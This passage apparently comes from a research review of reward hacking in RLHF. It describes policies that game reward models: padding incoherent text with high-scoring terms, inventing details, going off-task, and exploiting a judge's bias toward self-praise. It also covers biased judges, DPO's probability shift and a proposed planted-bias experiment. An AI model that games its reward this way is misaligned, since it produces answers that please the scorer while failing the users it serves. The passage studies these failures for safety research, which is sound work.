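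Some shortcuts are on nobody's list, such as the bonus for invented details that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found with their automated search. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes three recurring patterns in answers from ordinary PPO, and only one of them is verbosity. In another, the policy filled incoherent text with words that the reward model scored highly, such as aerospace terms in one answer. In the third, the policy stayed on topic but didn't do what the user wanted, as in a long answer about Caribbean travel that never gave the requested price comparison with Las Vegas. These are examples rather than counts, so they don't show how much each pattern lowered quality.

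The reward model might also make different mistakes about different unfamiliar answers, with no stable feature behind them. Gao and colleagues found less overoptimization with larger reward models, without removing any features from them. That fits this explanation, but larger models may also rely less on shortcuts. The story-writing experiment also supports this explanation. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, yet in seven of eight matched comparisons they led to policies with lower peak gold ratings. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself. But it shows that accuracy on fixed pairs can fail to reveal mistakes that matter during training.

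DPO can also shift probability to answers outside the dataset, which may have caused the decline in the experiment by Rafailov and colleagues even without a mistaken reward.

A biased judge can create an apparent loss or hide a real one. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of answers, Wang, Hao and colleagues found that the policy trained on instructions with a bonus for self-praise scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy without a planted bias. Yet the self-praising policy was 9.6 points worse at following instructions. Raychev and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with a different judge, and the results were inconclusive. The mathematics experiment is the best protected against this problem because a program checked each final answer, so judge bias can't explain the large fall in the 56% run.

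Planting a known bias could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could add a length bonus of known size to a reward, apply a method such as ODIN or a linear probe, and train policies over a range of KL budgets. They would also train one policy without the bonus. Any difference between the debiased curve and the curve without the bonus would measure the correction's error, whether it removed too little, removed too much or changed something else. Any fall in the curve without the bonus would have a cause other than the planted bias. Nobody appears to have run this experiment with a published debiasing method.
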